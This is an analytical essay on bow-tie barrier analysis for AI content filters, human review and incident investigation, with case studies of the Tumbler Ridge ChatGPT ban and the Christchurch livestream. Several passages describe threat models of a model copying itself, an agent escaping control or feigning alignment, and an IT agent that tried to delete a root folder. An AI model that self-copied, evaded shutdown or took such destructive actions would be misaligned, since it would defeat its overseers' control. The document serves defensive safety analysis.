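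Automation bias depends on who takes part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked people to identify aircraft, then gave some of them AI advice that contradicted their answer. Participants from the general public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and those from the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts do tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Trained reviewers may be less prone to the bias than these experiments suggest.

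A different bias is more likely to increase the chatbot's misses. People answer "no" more readily when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they still missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

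Taking a majority vote of seven people didn't help, because when each person is right less than half the time, the majority of a larger group is wrong more often. The students were not professionals, so the 51.1% miss rate can't be applied directly to the reviewers. But only 1.9% of the chatbot's flags are real, which is an even lower rate than in the study. If the reviewers also missed 51.1% of the real demands flagged to them, 535 of the 1,000 demands would get through.

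Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a commercial labelling platform. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the ordinary images but raised their share to 50% among the images on which workers received feedback. Workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. The developer could mix practice items into the review queue, half of them harmful, and tell reviewers straight away whether they were right. These items would also serve as the drills needed to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

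Agreement between reviewers is poor evidence of accuracy when they all see the classifier's output. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements. One reviewer marked far fewer faulty scenes than a colleague when working without the AI's findings on screen, but marked 59% of scenes with them, close to the other reviewers' 64%. Five people are too few for a general estimate, but the change shows how seeing the same AI findings can make reviewers' separate judgements look alike.

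### Where people add something

Ringstad and colleagues criticize proposed approaches to AI risk for relying too much on people as the "ultimate barrier". These approaches assume that human oversight and meaningful control are possible. An analyst can test that assumption by treating review as a safety-critical task with a workload, time limit and error rate, none of which the phrase "human in the loop" describes.

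Despite this criticism, Bridges and colleagues value operators because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. If the chatbot's reviewers clear 95% of false flags, the number of harmless replies withheld falls from 49,995 to about 2,500, but 95 more harmful replies reach users. That restores 500 harmless replies for each additional harmful one, which may be acceptable for rude language but is far too few for weapons instructions.

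People can also catch what a classifier misses, provided they look at it and their mistakes differ from the classifier's. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who labelled text without machine suggestions made more random errors, while those who corrected suggestions made more systematic ones. A reviewer might catch a miss by knowing that ingredients that look harmless in a list are dangerous in combination. Markussen and colleagues consider deep insight into the process more important, in most cases, than insight into how the AI works. Their view supports hiring chemists as reviewers for a filter against poison recipes.

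### Arrangements that restore independence

The developer can use the same reviewers, with the same 90% accuracy, in several ways. The table uses the chatbot's numbers and assumes that the two readers in the second row make independent mistakes.

| Arrangement | Harmful replies that reach users | Hours of reading a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides on each flag | 145 | 425 |
| Two reviewers read each flag, and either can withhold the reply | 60 | 849 |
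| Automatic blocking, no reviewers | 50 | 0 |
| Automatic blocking, plus review of 10,000 random unflagged replies | 50 | 83 |
| Automatic blocking, plus review of replies scoring just below the threshold | 28 | 417 |
| Automatic blocking, plus review of every unflagged reply | 5 | 82,900 |

Only the last arrangement reduces the total to the 5 misses calculated by multiplication, and it would take nearly 14,000 people a day. A second reader for each flag corrects many of the first reader's mistakes but cannot bring the total below the classifier's 50 misses.

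Reviewing replies just below the threshold makes much better use of people. As in the earlier sampling example, 25 harmful replies a day, half of those the classifier misses, score between 0.3 and 0.5, along with 50,000 harmless ones. If the software holds all of these until someone has read them, the reviewers stop about 22 of the 25. The workload is about the same as for reading every flag, but a reviewer's mistake no longer releases a reply that the classifier would have blocked. However, the 49,995 false alarms remain unless the developer also lets users appeal. The classifier and the reviewers still count as one barrier, because the classifier's score determines which replies people read.

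Random sampling of unflagged replies is independent of the score, but it stops almost nothing on the chatbot because so few unflagged replies are harmful. It is more useful where errors are common and people can still correct them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the American food aid programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions still reached the target error rate if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if unflagged cases also received ordinary review. Ordinary review could also find kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

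In the combined arrangement, nobody gave a flagged case an ordinary review afterwards, so an error stayed if the first person failed to correct it. The developer of a review system should therefore also recheck some flags that reviewers have cleared.

User reports don't depend on the classifier either, but they require someone to see the content and object to it. Someone who asked the chatbot for a poison recipe is very unlikely to report receiving it. Even when many people see the content, reports may come too late, as they did when a gunman livestreamed an attack on Facebook in 2019.

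Reviewers judge more independently when they cannot see the classifier's score, though they still see only the replies it selects. Mixing some unflagged replies into the queue helps further, because reviewers can no longer assume that the classifier flagged every reply they see. The developer can then compare the reviewers' judgements with the classifier's to measure how often both make the same mistake.

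### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse detection had found the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company had banned the account but not told the police.

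In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. CP24 (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

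People disagree about how OpenAI reached its decision. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of the province's lawsuit. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the suit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits by victims and families. A California judge has ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Until they are public, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

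On a bow tie whose top event is the start of an attack, the classifier performed its function by flagging the account for human review. The reviewers' decision then led to a ban, which can block an account but can't physically prevent a shooting. The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either, since OpenAI later discovered a second account. An analyst could count a ban as a barrier only where an attacker needs the chatbot's help.

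The reviewers had enough time, because the attack came about eight months later. The referral criteria seem to have been a bigger problem. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made them more flexible, because a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account. If the old criteria required those details, more careful reading would not have changed the decision.

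However, looser criteria also lead reviewers to refer more people who are not dangerous. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that flags for rare violence, like the chatbot's flags, are mostly false alarms even when the test is good. Suppose one in 10,000 users flagged for violent conversations would go on to attack someone. If reviewers recognised 90% of the future attackers and wrongly selected 1% of the other users, they would refer about 101 people for every 10,000 flagged, of whom only about one would be dangerous.

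According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". An investigator should test that claim. A call would have given the police information, but they would still have had to judge the threat, find legal grounds to act and do something that prevented an attack eight months later. A barrier labelled "report to police" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the police response.

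## What published bow ties of AI systems credit and leave out

Published bow ties of AI systems contain many entries, such as "report to police", that stop nothing by themselves. An analyst drawing a bow tie for a chatbot will probably look for a published example to copy, and should know which of its entries meet the CCPS/EI rule.

Most of these diagrams are illustrations that get one paragraph in a longer work about risk management, and their creators often use broader terms than "barrier". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI standards, defines a risk management measure as anything designed to lower risk, alone or together with other measures, including ways of identifying risks. Its bow tie is consistent with that definition, but a reader who counts every box in it as a barrier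 will overstate the protection.

### Eight diagrams

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, and they sketch two bow ties. In one, a model copies itself during or right after training, perhaps because it has access to extra hardware or persuades someone to provide it. In the other, users get around the limits on an API, for example by opening several accounts or stealing other users' keys.

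The bow tie in Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue is the closest to the invented chatbot, since its top event is an AI providing information on how to make bioweapons. A table of risk analysis methods in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a bow tie whose top event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Markussen and colleagues present a simplified bow tie for industry, in which an AI system delivers data or a command that makes an operation unsafe. *embedding safety in ml development*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses the method for misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

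The other two diagrams are about vehicles. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) analyses an aircraft that taxis by itself and uses a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simulated self-driving car that meets an obstruction in the road.

The table counts complete barriers, so entries that work only together count as one.

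| Bow tie | Top event | Entries before it | Entries after it | Barriers left | What it states about failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and Schuett, copying | A model copies itself | Air gap; approval by several people | Physical access controls; copy detection; response plan | 3 of 5 | Nothing |
| Koessler and Schuett, API | Users bypass API limits | Authentication; rate limit per IP address; device limit per key | Alerts; human review; account suspension | 4 of 6 | Nothing |
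| Gipiškis and colleagues | An AI provides bioweapons information | Training data filtering; red teaming | Know-your-customer policy; output filtering | 1 or 2 of 4 | Nothing |
| Touzet and colleagues | People lose control of an AI agent | Red teaming; limited computing power; interpretability tools | International shutdown protocol; human oversight; response plan | 2 of 6 | Nothing |
| Markussen and colleagues | An industrial AI makes an operation unsafe | Seven, including testing, alerts and firewalls | Manual override; independent control; shutdown; operational restrictions; firefighting | 5 to 7 of 12 | Two dependences |
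| *embedding safety in ml development* | Harm from a misaligned AI | Isolation, limits on computing power and others | Off switch and others | 2 of 11 | How most entries fail |
| Denney and Pai | An aircraft strays too far from the centreline | Runtime monitoring; controller failover; redundancy; perception failover | Emergency braking | 3 of 5 | A count of failures |
| Hartsell and colleagues | A car's main controller fails to handle an obstruction | Two that depend on monitor readings | Automatic emergency braking | At least 1 of 3 | Success probabilities |

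These counts are generous, because none of the diagrams comes with enough evidence to show that a barrier is effective, independent, auditable and available. The automatic shutdown in Markussen and colleagues' diagram is probably the strongest candidate. It contains no AI, and if it has its own sensors, engineers can test it against all four criteria like any other safety function.

### Tests, monitors and plans

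Two of the diagrams include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a preventive entry. A red-team exercise can't withhold a reply that the system produces after the exercise ends. Testers may find that a filter misses a certain disguise, and the developer may then retrain the filter, but the filter is what withholds the reply. Red teaming is therefore at most a degradation control. The same is true of the regular testing and validation in Markussen and colleagues' diagram.

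The Alignment Forum post is more open about this than the longer works. It includes tests of whether a model seeks power over the world, but says that such a test is "not a barrier per se" because it only identifies dangerous behaviour.

Monitoring does operate during an incident, but it usually supplies only the "detect" element. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as mainly supporting detection and escalation. The interpretability tools in Touzet and colleagues' diagram, which help researchers understand what happens inside a model, also need someone to act on their output.

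The preventive side of Markussen and colleagues' bow tie has four detectors: real-time alerts, checks on incoming data, comparison with other software, and estimates of the AI's own uncertainty. A fifth entry restricts the AI to giving advice, so that a person makes the critical decisions and can complete the barrier by rejecting a bad result. These five entries make only one barrier, because a person who trusts the AI too much may dismiss all four warnings. Firewalls and other security measures are a second barrier, but only against malicious actions, one of eight threats in the diagram. The seventh entry, testing, is not a barrier, so the diagram has two preventive barriers, and only one of them applies to most threats.

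The operator may also be the weak point after the top event. Manual override, independent control and shutdown all need the independent detection that Markussen and colleagues call for. If each relies on an operator to notice the condition, the three entries count as one barrier. With separate automatic detection, they could count as three, so the table gives a range.

Response plans appear in two diagrams. A plan tells people what to do, but they must first notice the problem and have the means to fix it. In Koessler and Schuett's diagram, automated copy detection could alert staff, who would follow the plan and delete the copies. The detection, plan and deletion together form one barrier, provided that staff can find every copy.

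Touzet and colleagues' three entries after the top event also combine into one barrier, in which people overseeing the agent notice a problem, consult the response plan and start the shutdown. But the top event is the loss of effective control, so the usual means of oversight may no longer work by then. The barrier deserves credit only if the shutdown would work on an agent that no longer follows instructions. On the preventive side, the only entry left is limited computing power. It could stop an AI from improving itself rapidly, but it is a poor defence against another threat in the diagram, deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

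Some entries, such as filtering dangerous texts out of the training data, change the hazard itself. An analyst should account for them at the source, as with trained refusals. Five of the eleven measures in the Alignment Forum post also belong at the source, including the "satisficer", an AI that stops once it has achieved a set amount of its goal. According to the post, most of its measures are still research topics. Its two remaining barriers are isolating the AI from the outside world and an off switch, which requires somebody to decide when to use it.

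### Barriers on the wrong side

Gipiškis and colleagues classify output censoring as a reactive barrier, which acts after the top event. Their top event is the AI providing bioweapons information, and by then it is too late to withhold that reply. A filter could still stop the next reply, but that would be a new demand. The placement would be right if the top event were the model writing the information, but "providing" suggests that somebody receives it, so the filter belongs on the left, with the preventive barriers.

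The know-your-customer policy, under which a company checks who its customers are, has a similar problem. It is a barrier before the top event only if the company refuses access to people who fail the check. Recording names alone may help the police find someone afterwards, but it doesn't stop that person from using the information. The diagram therefore has one or two barriers, all before the top event.

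That leaves nothing on the right side. A mitigation barrier would have to act after a person has the instructions but before they have a finished weapon. For example, a supplier might refuse to sell them a dangerous material. An AI developer doesn't control such a barrier and may not think of it when diagramming its own safeguards. An empty right side is better than one filled with measures from the left, because it lets managers see that they have no protection of their own once a harmful reply gets through.

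Koessler and Schuett's API diagram has a different fault. Its top event, users bypassing rate limits, is the failure of a safeguard. The harm in their example is users collecting enough of a model's outputs to train another model. If the analyst makes that collection the top event, the rate limit becomes a barrier against it. Authentication, the device limit and the limit per IP address become degradation controls that keep users from evading the rate limit. The alerts, human review and account suspension together form a second barrier, which works only if the company suspends the account before the user has collected enough outputs. This version has two barriers instead of the table's four.

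The diagram of a model copying itself has physical access controls on both sides. If the model escaped by getting past those controls, the analyst can't credit the same controls with limiting the damage afterwards. Controls on other hardware might still limit it, but the analyst would have to name that hardware. Two of the listed consequences, that the model evades its off switch and that nobody notices the copying, are barrier failures. Listing them as consequences is the same mistake as listing a failed valve as a threat.

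Koessler and Schuett mention that more sophisticated bow ties include degradation factors and the controls against them, but their two short examples leave these out. For instance, an air gap fails if an engineer connects a laptop to the isolated network, and approval by several people fails if they all trust the same misleading request.

### What developers of AI agents drew

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) held interviews of about an hour with 35 IBM developers from different product teams who build AI agents for tasks such as customer support and IT. Each developer drew one bow tie for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. These diagrams can show what companies do in practice, unlike the sketches in review papers. The interviewers asked which preventive and protective controls the team had applied, "either technical or non-technical", so developers could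 give a wider range of answers than the CCPS/EI rule allows.

Lee and colleagues report the controls for the whole group, so readers can't count the barriers in each diagram. The table shows most of the controls and how many developers described each one.

| Control | Developers | Could it be a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows and restricted responses | 15 | Usually a change to the agent itself |
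| Checks on the agent's actions or results | 14 | Yes, if a failed check stops the action |
| Backups, monitoring, code review and testing | 14 | A backup might be; the rest mostly support other measures |
| Traces, notices, explanations and source references | 13 | No, they rely on a user to spot the error |
| Filtering of data going in or out | 11 | Yes, if the software blocks or masks the data |
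| Access control | 9 | Yes, if software enforces it |
| Limits on tools and their use | 8 | Yes, if the agent has no other way to act |
| Human approval or revision of actions | 7 | Yes, if the action waits for approval |
| Time-outs | 3 | Yes, against an agent that runs for too long |

Whether a control is a barrier depends on how the product implements it. One developer's agent had access to a confidential sales database and to Google Search, and it was never supposed to use the two together. That rule is a functional barrier if ordinary software enforces it, but if it is only written in the agent's prompt, the agent can break it. Another developer, worried about such violations, said the constraints "are not really constraints".

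Human approval can be a strong barrier when it covers a few dangerous actions. One agent, for example, asked for confirmation before deleting a policy. Another developer's IT agent showed the need for such checks when the company's cybersecurity team noticed it trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the files on a computer. Some developers instead made actions reversible, which works as a mitigation barrier if someone notices the mistake in time, but two developers pointed out that not every action can be undone.

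The developers often acknowledged weaknesses that the published sketches leave out. Seventeen of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, in many cases because the controls were themselves language models. One said that adding such a control meant "introducing another point of failure". Another said that a validator, a second agent that checks the first one's work, had too little training on the subject to judge every explanation, and a third called the team's disclaimer "a crappy solution".

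The developers said much less about how often controls fail. Ten had trouble assessing risks at all, for example because nobody could say which answers from a legal agent were correct. One set a minimum success rate of 80%, but for the agent rather than for a safeguard around it. Lee and colleagues sampled people at one company who had already worked on these risks, so teams elsewhere may well know less about their safeguards.

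### Vehicle bow ties with failure rates

Denney and Pai's diagram is more useful than the others because it is narrower. It covers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind. The threats are a controller that steers the aircraft off course and centreline markings that the system can't see. The top event is the aircraft exceeding its permitted distance from the centreline, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway.

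Even this diagram has fewer barriers under the CCPS/EI rule. Runtime monitoring needs something to act on its warnings, such as the switch to a backup controller, and "redundancy" doesn't name what is duplicated. But Denney and Pai treat each barrier as a system of smaller controls with its own analysis, so these labels may stand for controls they don't name. The two failovers and the emergency braking are the clearest barriers.

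Denney and Pai define a barrier's integrity as the probability that it does its job in the stated conditions, which is one minus its PFD. They also specify how to check it in service. For the perception failover, operators count how often the aircraft fails to disengage the neural network when it should, and compare the total with a limit for a given number of taxi operations. The chatbot filter's limit of 38 misses in 500 demands works the same way.

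This kind of count can reveal a barrier that people have weakened on purpose. In Denney and Pai's example, an airport wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway, so the operator waits longer before disengaging the neural network. Traffic moves faster and nothing goes wrong, so the change looks safe although the risk has risen. A chatbot developer who raises a filter's threshold to please users could make the same mistake.

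Hartsell and colleagues give each barrier a success probability that changes with the conditions. For example, the car's emergency braking is less likely to succeed in heavier rain and doesn't work at all if the radar has failed. The calculation multiplies probabilities as in layer of protection analysis, but the software updates each barrier's chance of failure while the car is driving. In 600 simulated runs, the risk estimates correlated strongly with actual collisions. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) reuses the diagram and takes its barrier probabilities from calibration data rather than an expert's guess.

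Hartsell and colleagues say they assume that no two barriers share a way of failing. Their method can reduce the error this causes by accounting for shared conditions that the car measures. If rain weakens two barriers, the software can use a lower probability of success for both. Separating familiar from unfamiliar demands improved the estimate for the chatbot's two filters in the same way. A shared weakness that nobody measures would still make the risk estimate too low.

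The vehicle diagrams have an advantage that a chatbot analyst can't copy, because distance from a centreline is measurable and a simulator can produce hundreds of runs in known conditions. A chatbot analyst can still write a test result, a known failure mode and any shared dependence beside each barrier, but none of the generative AI bow ties in the comparison includes a miss rate.

### The case for STPA

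Some safety researchers object that bow ties are too simple for AI, however carefully the analyst chooses the barriers. Koessler and Schuett recommend the method but concede that it assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, where each company's decisions affect what the others do.

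The main alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when no component breaks. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each process, which actions they can take and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst asks how each control action could become unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for what could cause each of these problems.

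Their example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero. Two controllers rely on this signal, and both can then misjudge what the aircraft is doing, which makes the landing dangerous if the crew doesn't brake by hand. An analyst who drew the two controllers as separate barriers in a bow tie would miss the problem unless they had checked whether the controllers were independent.

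Touzet and colleagues' table includes an STPA example next to their bow tie. In the example, an automated policy engine checks a language model's outputs, and staff monitor the model after release. The engine approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed, and a malicious user obtains instructions for making a pathogen. The bow tie includes neither this failure mode nor the timing problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the bow tie deals with a much vaguer event.

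STPA could also find a weakness in the feedback that reaches the staff who set the invented chatbot's threshold. They get complaints about the 49,995 harmless messages blocked each day, but none about the 50 harmful replies that get through. They may reasonably respond by raising the threshold. If that increased the miss rate from 5% to 11%, the filter would no longer achieve a tenfold reduction, even though the classifier, the blocking software and the staff had all worked as intended.

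*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites the view that STPA is better at capturing the emergent behavior of a whole system than the behavior of its individual components. That makes it attractive for AI, but Koessler and Schuett report that its advantage over older methods is still contested. Its inventors say it finds more causes of accidents, while others think it may only find different ones. It also takes a long time to learn and use, and has no standard procedure.

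### What a bow tie is for

A bow tie can be useful without discovering hazards. Koessler and Schuett cite the observation that the method often makes existing knowledge explicit without producing new knowledge. That seriously limits its use for finding unknown dangers, but matters less when deciding whether a known filter deserves credit on a known path. STPA, as they describe it, produces a list of unsafe actions and their causes, so an analyst using it would still need to measure how often the filter misses.

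Engineers already combine bow ties with methods for finding threats. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts systematically check a plant's operation for possible deviations. These deviations become threats on the bow tie, and the safeguards found in the study help identify its barriers. Analysts could use STPA in the same way to find the threats and degradation factors for a chatbot's bow tie.

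Analysts can also extend the bow tie to show how accidental failures and deliberate attacks affect each other. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) does this in one diagram, using an outage at Facebook as its example. The diagram came after the outage, so it is better evidence that a bow tie can record such interactions than that it can predict them.

The reply works only if someone has already identified the threats. A threat nobody has thought of has no path on the diagram, and a tidy bow tie may discourage people from looking for others. The reply is also weaker for Touzet and colleagues' scenario of losing control over an AI agent than for a chatbot filter, because the threats in that scenario may interact and the agent may work against several barriers at once.

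Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with a bow tie, because it is quick, and to use STPA for the complex parts. For a learned filter, the complex part is often how people adjust it. Once an STPA analysis has shown that complaints lead people to raise the chatbot's threshold, the analyst can add this pressure to the bow tie as a degradation factor. The filter's sample performance standard already includes the matching degradation control, a ban on changing the threshold without a retest.

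## Investigating a failure of every layer: the Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook had a classifier for violent video, about 15,000 human reviewers, a reporting tool for viewers, and software that recognises copies of banned videos. None of these stopped the broadcast, and hundreds of thousands of copies appeared on Facebook within a day.

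An investigator can use a bow tie after an event like this to work out what each barrier did. Pitblado, Potts and colleagues (2015) argue in *A method for barrier‐based incident investigation* that many investigation methods either have no close link to a site's risk assessment or are very hard to apply, so companies miss lessons about major accidents. If the investigation and the bow tie use the same barriers, investigators can match each finding to a barrier on the diagram that somebody has to correct.

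### The steps of a barrier failure analysis

The US Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1197-2024* (2024) includes barrier analysis among four commonly used methods for finding the causes of an accident. Guides divide the work up differently, but these steps cover it:

1. Fix the timeline before discussing causes, and note the source of each time.
2. Draw the path from the threat to the top event and on to the harm. Two top events need two paths.
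3. List the barriers on each path, including any that people expected but nobody had built.
4. Label what each barrier did.
5. Ask why, and keep asking until the answer is something that somebody could have changed.
6. Look for one condition behind several failures.
7. Guard against hindsight by asking what people knew at the time, and what a proposed change would do on an ordinary day.

For the first step, the US Department of Energy's *DOE-HDBK-1208-2012, Volume II* (2012) recommends a comparative timeline, which sets the work people did beside the work they had planned. The investigator starts by asking about the differences between the two.

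*Barriers and root cause analysis* (2018) labels a barrier as failed, not used or nonexistent. "Not used" there means that workers chose not to use an available barrier, which is unfair to a reviewer who never received the item. *Barrier analysis* adds "inadequate" and "degraded". The following five labels suit a learned filter better.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
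| Missing | Nobody had put the barrier on this path | An interface launched without the filter |
| Unavailable | The barrier was out of service | The filter timed out and the reply passed |
| Not called on | The barrier was ready, but nothing triggered it | Reviewers never received the reply |
| Failed | The barrier could have handled the demand but didn't | The blocking software ignored a flag |
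| Inadequate | The barrier worked as designed, but the design couldn't handle the demand | The classifier gave a new disguise a low score |

The choice between "failed" and "inadequate" matters most because it determines the remedy. An engineer can repair a failed barrier, but repairing an inadequate one only restores the design that let the threat through.

### Fixing the timeline

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry established most of the times below. Facebook's account comes from *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, which Guy Rosen, a vice president at the company, posted the week after the attack.

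| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.26 pm | The gunman's Facebook status links to copies of a manifesto on seven file-sharing sites |
| 1.28 pm | An anonymous message on the discussion board 8chan announces the attack and links to the Facebook page |
| 1.32 pm | An email about the attack goes to 34 recipients, including the prime minister's office |
| 1.33 pm | The broadcast begins |
| 1.40 pm | The shooting begins at the first mosque |
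| 1.41 pm | Police receive the first emergency call from the scene |
| 1.51 pm | The broadcast ends |
| 1.52 pm | The gunman reaches the second mosque |
| 1.59 pm | Police reach the second mosque |
| About 2.02 pm | Facebook receives the first user report of the video |
| Not public | Police alert Facebook, which removes the video within minutes |

Rosen puts the first report 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended, which makes the broadcast 17 minutes long. The commission's times give a length of about 18 minutes, but the commission rounds to the minute, so the two accounts are consistent.

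The time of the police alert is a bigger problem. In CNN's *Facebook says it's policing its platform, but it didn't catch a livestream*, Mia Garlick of Facebook New Zealand says that police alerted the company "shortly after the livestream commenced" and that it quickly removed the video. Rosen agrees that the removal took only minutes. But he also says that users reported the video 29 minutes after it started, which they could hardly have done if Facebook had already taken it down, so police probably called later than Garlick's statement suggests. Rosen gives no time for the call and mentions that police had asked the company to withhold some details. An investigator should leave the entry open, because how long the video stayed up affects how well every other barrier appears to have performed.

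### The live broadcast

On the first path, the hazard is a service that lets almost anyone broadcast live video to the public, and the threat is a person who uses it to broadcast a killing. The top event is viewers seeing the killing live, which can't have happened before 1.40 pm. The shooting itself belongs on a different bow tie, because Facebook controlled no barrier between the gunman and the worshippers.

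A classifier can detect violence in a live broadcast only once the violence is on screen, and by then viewers can see it too. Facebook's classifier was therefore a mitigation barrier, which could at best have cut the broadcast short. Only a barrier that acted before 1.40 pm, such as a rule about who may broadcast, could have prevented the top event.

| Barrier | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
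| Rule on who may broadcast | It applied only to users who had broken a rule while live | Missing |
| Classifier, reviewers and removal | The video scored low, so reviewers received nothing | Inadequate |
| Live reports, accelerated review and removal | Fewer than 200 people watched, and none reported it | Not called on |
| Accelerated review of recently ended broadcasts | The first report was not about suicide, so it went into the ordinary queue | Inadequate |
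| Police alert and removal | Facebook removed the video | Worked, but after the broadcast |

The first entry comes from a leaked company review dated 27 June 2019, which Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes. Before the attack, Facebook could have flagged an account internally as a possible terrorist's and still let its owner broadcast. Soon after the attack, the company introduced a "one-strike" rule, which suspends users from live video for a period such as 30 days after one serious violation of any kind. This rule would have blocked the gunman's broadcast only if he already had a violation on record, or if somebody had reviewed his 1.26 pm status update and acted on it within seven minutes.

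Rosen says the classifier missed the video because it lacked training examples. A classifier needs thousands of them, and attacks like this one are rare. Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019) reports that Facebook's Neil Potts told British lawmakers the company had not previously come across terrorist footage filmed from the attacker's own viewpoint. On that account, the classifier worked as it had been trained to, so "inadequate" describes it better than "failed".

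The leaked review adds that Facebook's systems could detect violent violations only "after 5 minutes of broadcast". This delay was a real weakness, but the low score explains the miss. Gizmodo calls the delay far too long for a gunman who starts filming as the violence starts, but on the commission's timeline, the broadcast had already run for seven minutes when the shooting began. Even if the five minutes ran from the first shot, they would have been over by 1.45 pm, six minutes before the broadcast ended.

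Four months before the attack, Facebook had published figures that suggested much better protection. CNN reports that from July to September 2018 the company found 96.8% of "violence and graphic content" and 99.5% of "terrorist propaganda" before any user reported it. These percentages are shares of the material that Facebook eventually acted on, so they leave out any video that neither the software nor a user ever found. They are therefore not catch rates, and nobody could have used them to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the live classifier.

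### Why nobody reported it

Facebook puts reports of live video at the front of its review queue, so Rosen stresses that it received none during the broadcast. An analyst who accepts "not called on" as the whole answer would understate the company's responsibility. Its reviewers could decide and act, but on this path they depended on a viewer choosing to report the video, and Facebook couldn't count on that.

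The gunman also influenced who watched. According to the Royal Commission, his message on 8chan sent readers to the Facebook page and was meant to get them to spread the video. No source identifies the viewers, but if many of them came from that message, they were among the people least likely to report the video. In that case, viewer reports were not independent of the threat under the CCPS/EI rule, because the gunman could disable them by choosing the audience.

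Reporting was also harder than it needed to be. According to Gizmodo, users had to go through several steps to report violence or terrorism in a live video, and Facebook cut this to one click after the attack. That would help viewers who want to report a video, but not when the whole audience approves of what it sees.

The first report arrived at about 2.02 pm but didn't qualify for accelerated review. Facebook had extended this to recently ended broadcasts a year earlier, but only for videos that users reported for suicide, and this report and several later ones gave other reasons. The gunman had already left the second mosque when the first report arrived, so faster review couldn't have helped anyone there, but it could have limited the views. The original video was viewed about 4,000 times, fewer than 200 of them live, so roughly 19 in 20 views came after the broadcast had ended.

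### Would a broadcast delay have helped?

Some critics asked Facebook to delay live video briefly, as some television stations do. Rosen argues that a delay would not help because there are millions of live broadcasts a day. More importantly, Rosen says, it would slow down user reports, and therefore the response by reviewers and emergency services.

Rosen is right that a delay stops nothing by itself. It only gives a detector time to work before viewers see the video. With the system Facebook had in March 2019, a 30-second delay would not have helped, because the classifier gave this video a low score and the same people would have seen it 30 seconds later.

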